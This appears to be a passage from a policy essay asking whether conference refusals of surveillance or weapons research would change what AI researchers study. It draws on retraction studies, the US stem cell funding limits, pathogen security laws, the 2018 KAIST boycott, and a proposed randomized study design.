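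Campaigners could cite one result. When a retracted paper's findings were worthless, related papers lost about 8% of their citations if the authors had deceived people, and none if they had made an honest mistake. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientists partly feared for their reputations if they stayed close to a scandal. A retraction that openly called a paper complicit in persecution might have a similar effect, though editors nearly always cite consent or ethics approval instead. Scientists in industry also reacted much less to retractions than academics did, and companies build many of the surveillance systems that campaigners worry about.

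Retracted papers also remain in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked up a random sample of 400 retracted papers in a citation database and found 397. Of those, 212 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction, though the median was a single citation and some may have been critical. The study also searched for 38,422 retracted papers in a large collection of papers used to train AI models, and estimated that the collection contained about a third of them. For 79% of those it checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A language model could therefore learn a retracted method and explain it to a user without warning that the paper was retracted.

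### Stem cells and pathogens

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important studies in the field. They compared authors in the United States with authors elsewhere, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields had begun growing rapidly in 1998 after American breakthroughs, the policy affected only stem cell research, and laboratories couldn't easily switch between the two.

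American stem cell output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at leading universities recovered almost completely, and those with foreign partners were less affected to begin with. Furman and colleagues think that leading researchers found other money, and that some Americans kept working in the field with colleagues in countries with looser rules. Some states later paid for stem cell research, but little of that money had arrived when the recovery began.

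The policy reduced research for a few years, and then people found ways around it. Furman and colleagues expected such workarounds when a subject is exciting, other funding is available and scientists disagree with the restriction. The first two conditions clearly apply to computer vision. Whether scientists would disagree with a restriction probably depends on the paper, since more researchers would accept a rule against classifying faces by ethnicity than one against tracking people.

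The result again depended on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, the American decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrusted that comparison because many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cell and could move between them. Their method follows papers that build on a particular set of discoveries, so it would miss a scientist who left for an unrelated subject, which limits what it can show about the four outcomes.

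The rules on dangerous pathogens affected research differently. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, American laws required laboratories to register and guard the most dangerous microbes and toxins and to restrict who could handle them. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) discusses a study by Dias and colleagues of how much research each million dollars produced before and after these laws.

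| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Expected if it had followed the unregulated microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| A microbe outside the rules | 26 | 17 | 17 |

Output per dollar fell by about 35% even for the unregulated microbe, so the rules can't have caused the whole decline. The last column uses a simple calculation to adjust for that general fall. Anthrax research still produced about 73% fewer papers per dollar than expected, and Ebola research about 34% fewer. Morse warns against blaming the rules alone for the remaining decline. Funding had also increased enormously, and the extra money may have bought less research per dollar than the first grants did.

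The total number of papers on these pathogens still rose. The government had made the research more expensive while paying for much more of it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that scientists complained of overwhelming paperwork and had to spend research money on guards, cameras and walls. American laboratories also collaborated less with foreign ones.

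Neither case is strong evidence of what a conference could achieve. The stem cell policy took away funding, and the pathogen laws restricted access to the microbes. A computer vision researcher whose paper is refused still has the grant, the code and the computers, so the effect of a refusal is probably smaller. The pathogen case also suggests that a determined funder can overcome restrictions by spending more, as a defence ministry might.

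### The boycott of KAIST

The best argument that researchers can change military work by refusing to cooperate comes from South Korea. On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Reuters report carried by AKIpress listed the centre's subjects as command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and tracking and recognising objects. According to Fortune (2018), earlier and more alarming reports in the Korean press said the project aimed to produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

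On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its visitors or work with any part of it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

KAIST replied within hours that it had no plans to develop such weapons. The boycott's organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, told Times Higher Education that the reply left "some questions unanswered" and that he had heard of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre, including a submarine (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*). The researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April, after public assurances from KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, according to Times Higher Education's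 *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

The publicity seems to have made the difference. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no to 'killer robots'* reports Walsh saying that he had privately asked KAIST for assurances more than a month earlier but got a clear answer only after the announcement. The demand was also easy to meet, because it concerned one kind of weapon at one centre and KAIST could end the boycott by making a promise.

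The promise's effect is much less clear. KAIST said it had never planned to build these weapons, in which case it gave nothing up. If Walsh's information was right, KAIST may have dropped or altered some projects. Under the promise, the centre could continue work on all four of its stated subjects as long as a human kept control of any weapon. The researchers who ended the boycott had no way to inspect the laboratory.

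There seems to be no public account of what the centre did next, but KAIST's military ties continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems agreed to support AI research and training at KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. The website of KAIST's security and defence institute lists 2021 agreements with the air force and with Hanwha's space business. A separate and much older centre, KAIST's Center for AI Research, lists a 2020 project to add AI agents to an online military training system.

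The boycott got a public commitment within days, but there is no evidence that it reduced military research at KAIST. The research may have moved away from weapons that choose their own targets, or it may never have been aimed at them.

A conference would find it hard to copy the boycott. The boycotters threatened to cut off a whole university from well-known colleagues, which would have embarrassed its president as well as the people at the centre. Refusing one paper mainly hurts that paper's authors. A conference could ask an institution for a similar promise before accepting its work, but then it would be judging authors by where they work, as NeurIPS did over sanctions.

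### Where a refused author can go

How much a refusal matters depends on what the author would lose by going elsewhere.

| Exit | Cost to the author | Who can use the method |
|---|---|---|
| Post a preprint | No acceptance to list on a CV | Anyone, at once |
| Submit to another international venue | Months of delay, and perhaps a less prestigious name on the CV | Anyone, after the delay |
| Reword the paper and try again | A little work, and some risk if the venue investigates | Anyone |
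| Publish at a domestic conference | Fewer foreign readers | Anyone who finds and can read it |
| Take the work to a company | Perhaps no paper at all | The company and its customers |
| Do classified work | No public credit, and security restrictions | The state that paid for it |

Posting a preprint is the easiest way to publish refused work, and authors have often posted one before the refusal. A professor with a permanent job may lose very little by publishing only a preprint, but a doctoral student who needs two or three accepted papers to find work could lose a great deal. Refusal therefore puts the most pressure on the people with the least influence over what their laboratory studies.

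Most AI papers are rejected the first time, so submitting to another venue is normal. If only one conference refused surveillance research, it would delay such a paper by a few months, about as long as an unlucky set of reviews does. If all the leading conferences refused it, researchers could still publish the work but could no longer get the most valuable kind of credit for it.

How much a researcher loses by publishing at home depends on their employer. A paper at a domestic conference does little for a researcher whose university counts only famous international ones, but the university can change what it counts. After the NeurIPS sanctions dispute, Chinese scientific bodies asked how to make the country's own AI conferences more competitive. If foreign venues refuse more Chinese papers, they could therefore strengthen those conferences and make later refusals matter less. Researchers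 can also move, as Wanquan Liu did when he left Curtin University during its investigation and joined Sun Yat-sen University.

Academics lose the most by doing company or classified work, since it may end their publishing careers. A scientist at a police institute or an arms maker loses almost nothing. The harm falls instead on outsiders, who can't test an unpublished system for errors.

Refusals would therefore probably stop or redirect students and small university groups first, and security agencies last. In the stem cell study, the researchers with the most money and the best connections recovered soonest, which is consistent with this. Refusals could still help campaigners whose aims are long-term. If a police force relies on graduates who learned at university how to track people, discouraging students could affect the force in ten years, even if it notices nothing now.

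### A study that could answer the question

A good study would need two parts, because a refusal can affect both the authors who receive it and people who hear about it and never submit.

The first part would use disagreements between ethics committees. A conference with a rule against some kinds of surveillance research would send each paper on the subject to two separate committees. It would refuse a paper if both wanted to refuse it and let it through if both wanted to accept it. If they disagreed, a coin toss would decide. Authors already depend on luck, as the comparison of two committees at NeurIPS in 2021 showed, so this is less unfair than it sounds.

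The coin toss would create two groups of similar teams, one refused and one accepted. Researchers would follow both groups for five years and record whether each team was still working on the same task. They would search other venues, preprints, Chinese-language conferences and patents, and note changes of employer. Deciding whether a later paper is on the same task would take judgment, because a team may start writing "object" where it used to write "person", so the people deciding should not know which teams were refused.

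The number of teams depends on how small an effect the study should detect. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for the size of each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of accepted teams that continue the research and p₂ is the share of refused teams that do. If 80% of accepted teams and 60% of refused teams continue, a study needs about 80 teams in each group to detect the difference. If 75% of refused teams continue, it needs nearly 1,100 in each group.

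One conference couldn't supply those numbers quickly. CVPR's 16,000 submissions might include about 880 on surveillance tasks, if the share is the 5.5% that Acharya and colleagues found. Perhaps a quarter of those, or 220, would be good enough to accept. If the committees disagreed on a tenth of them, a coin toss would decide 22 papers a year, and even the smaller study would take more than seven years. Four conferences of that size could finish collecting papers in about two years. A study of weapons papers would take far longer, because a rule as narrow as the one at NeurIPS affects so few.

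The second part would look for effects on people who never submit. Several conferences would adopt the same rule in different years, in random order. Researchers could compare the growth of the restricted subject with the growth of others, before and after each conference adopted the rule. Medical imaging might be a reasonable comparison for person re-identification, since it uses similar neural networks but requires different data and partners. Researchers should use at least two comparison fields and check how many refused authors moved into each, because computer vision researchers can change subjects more easily than stem cell researchers can.

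Unpublished research would be the hardest outcome to measure. Patents and government contracts would reveal some of it, and confidential interviews would reveal more, but a police institute has no reason to answer questions. The study should report how many teams it lost track of and calculate the results twice, once assuming that all of those teams had stopped and once assuming that all had continued in secret. If the two results led to different conclusions, the study wouldn't show whether refusal stops research or hides it.

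The researchers would have to publish their definitions and comparison fields before the first coin toss. Otherwise each side could later choose the comparison that suited it, and the stem cell study shows that a different comparison field could favor one side.
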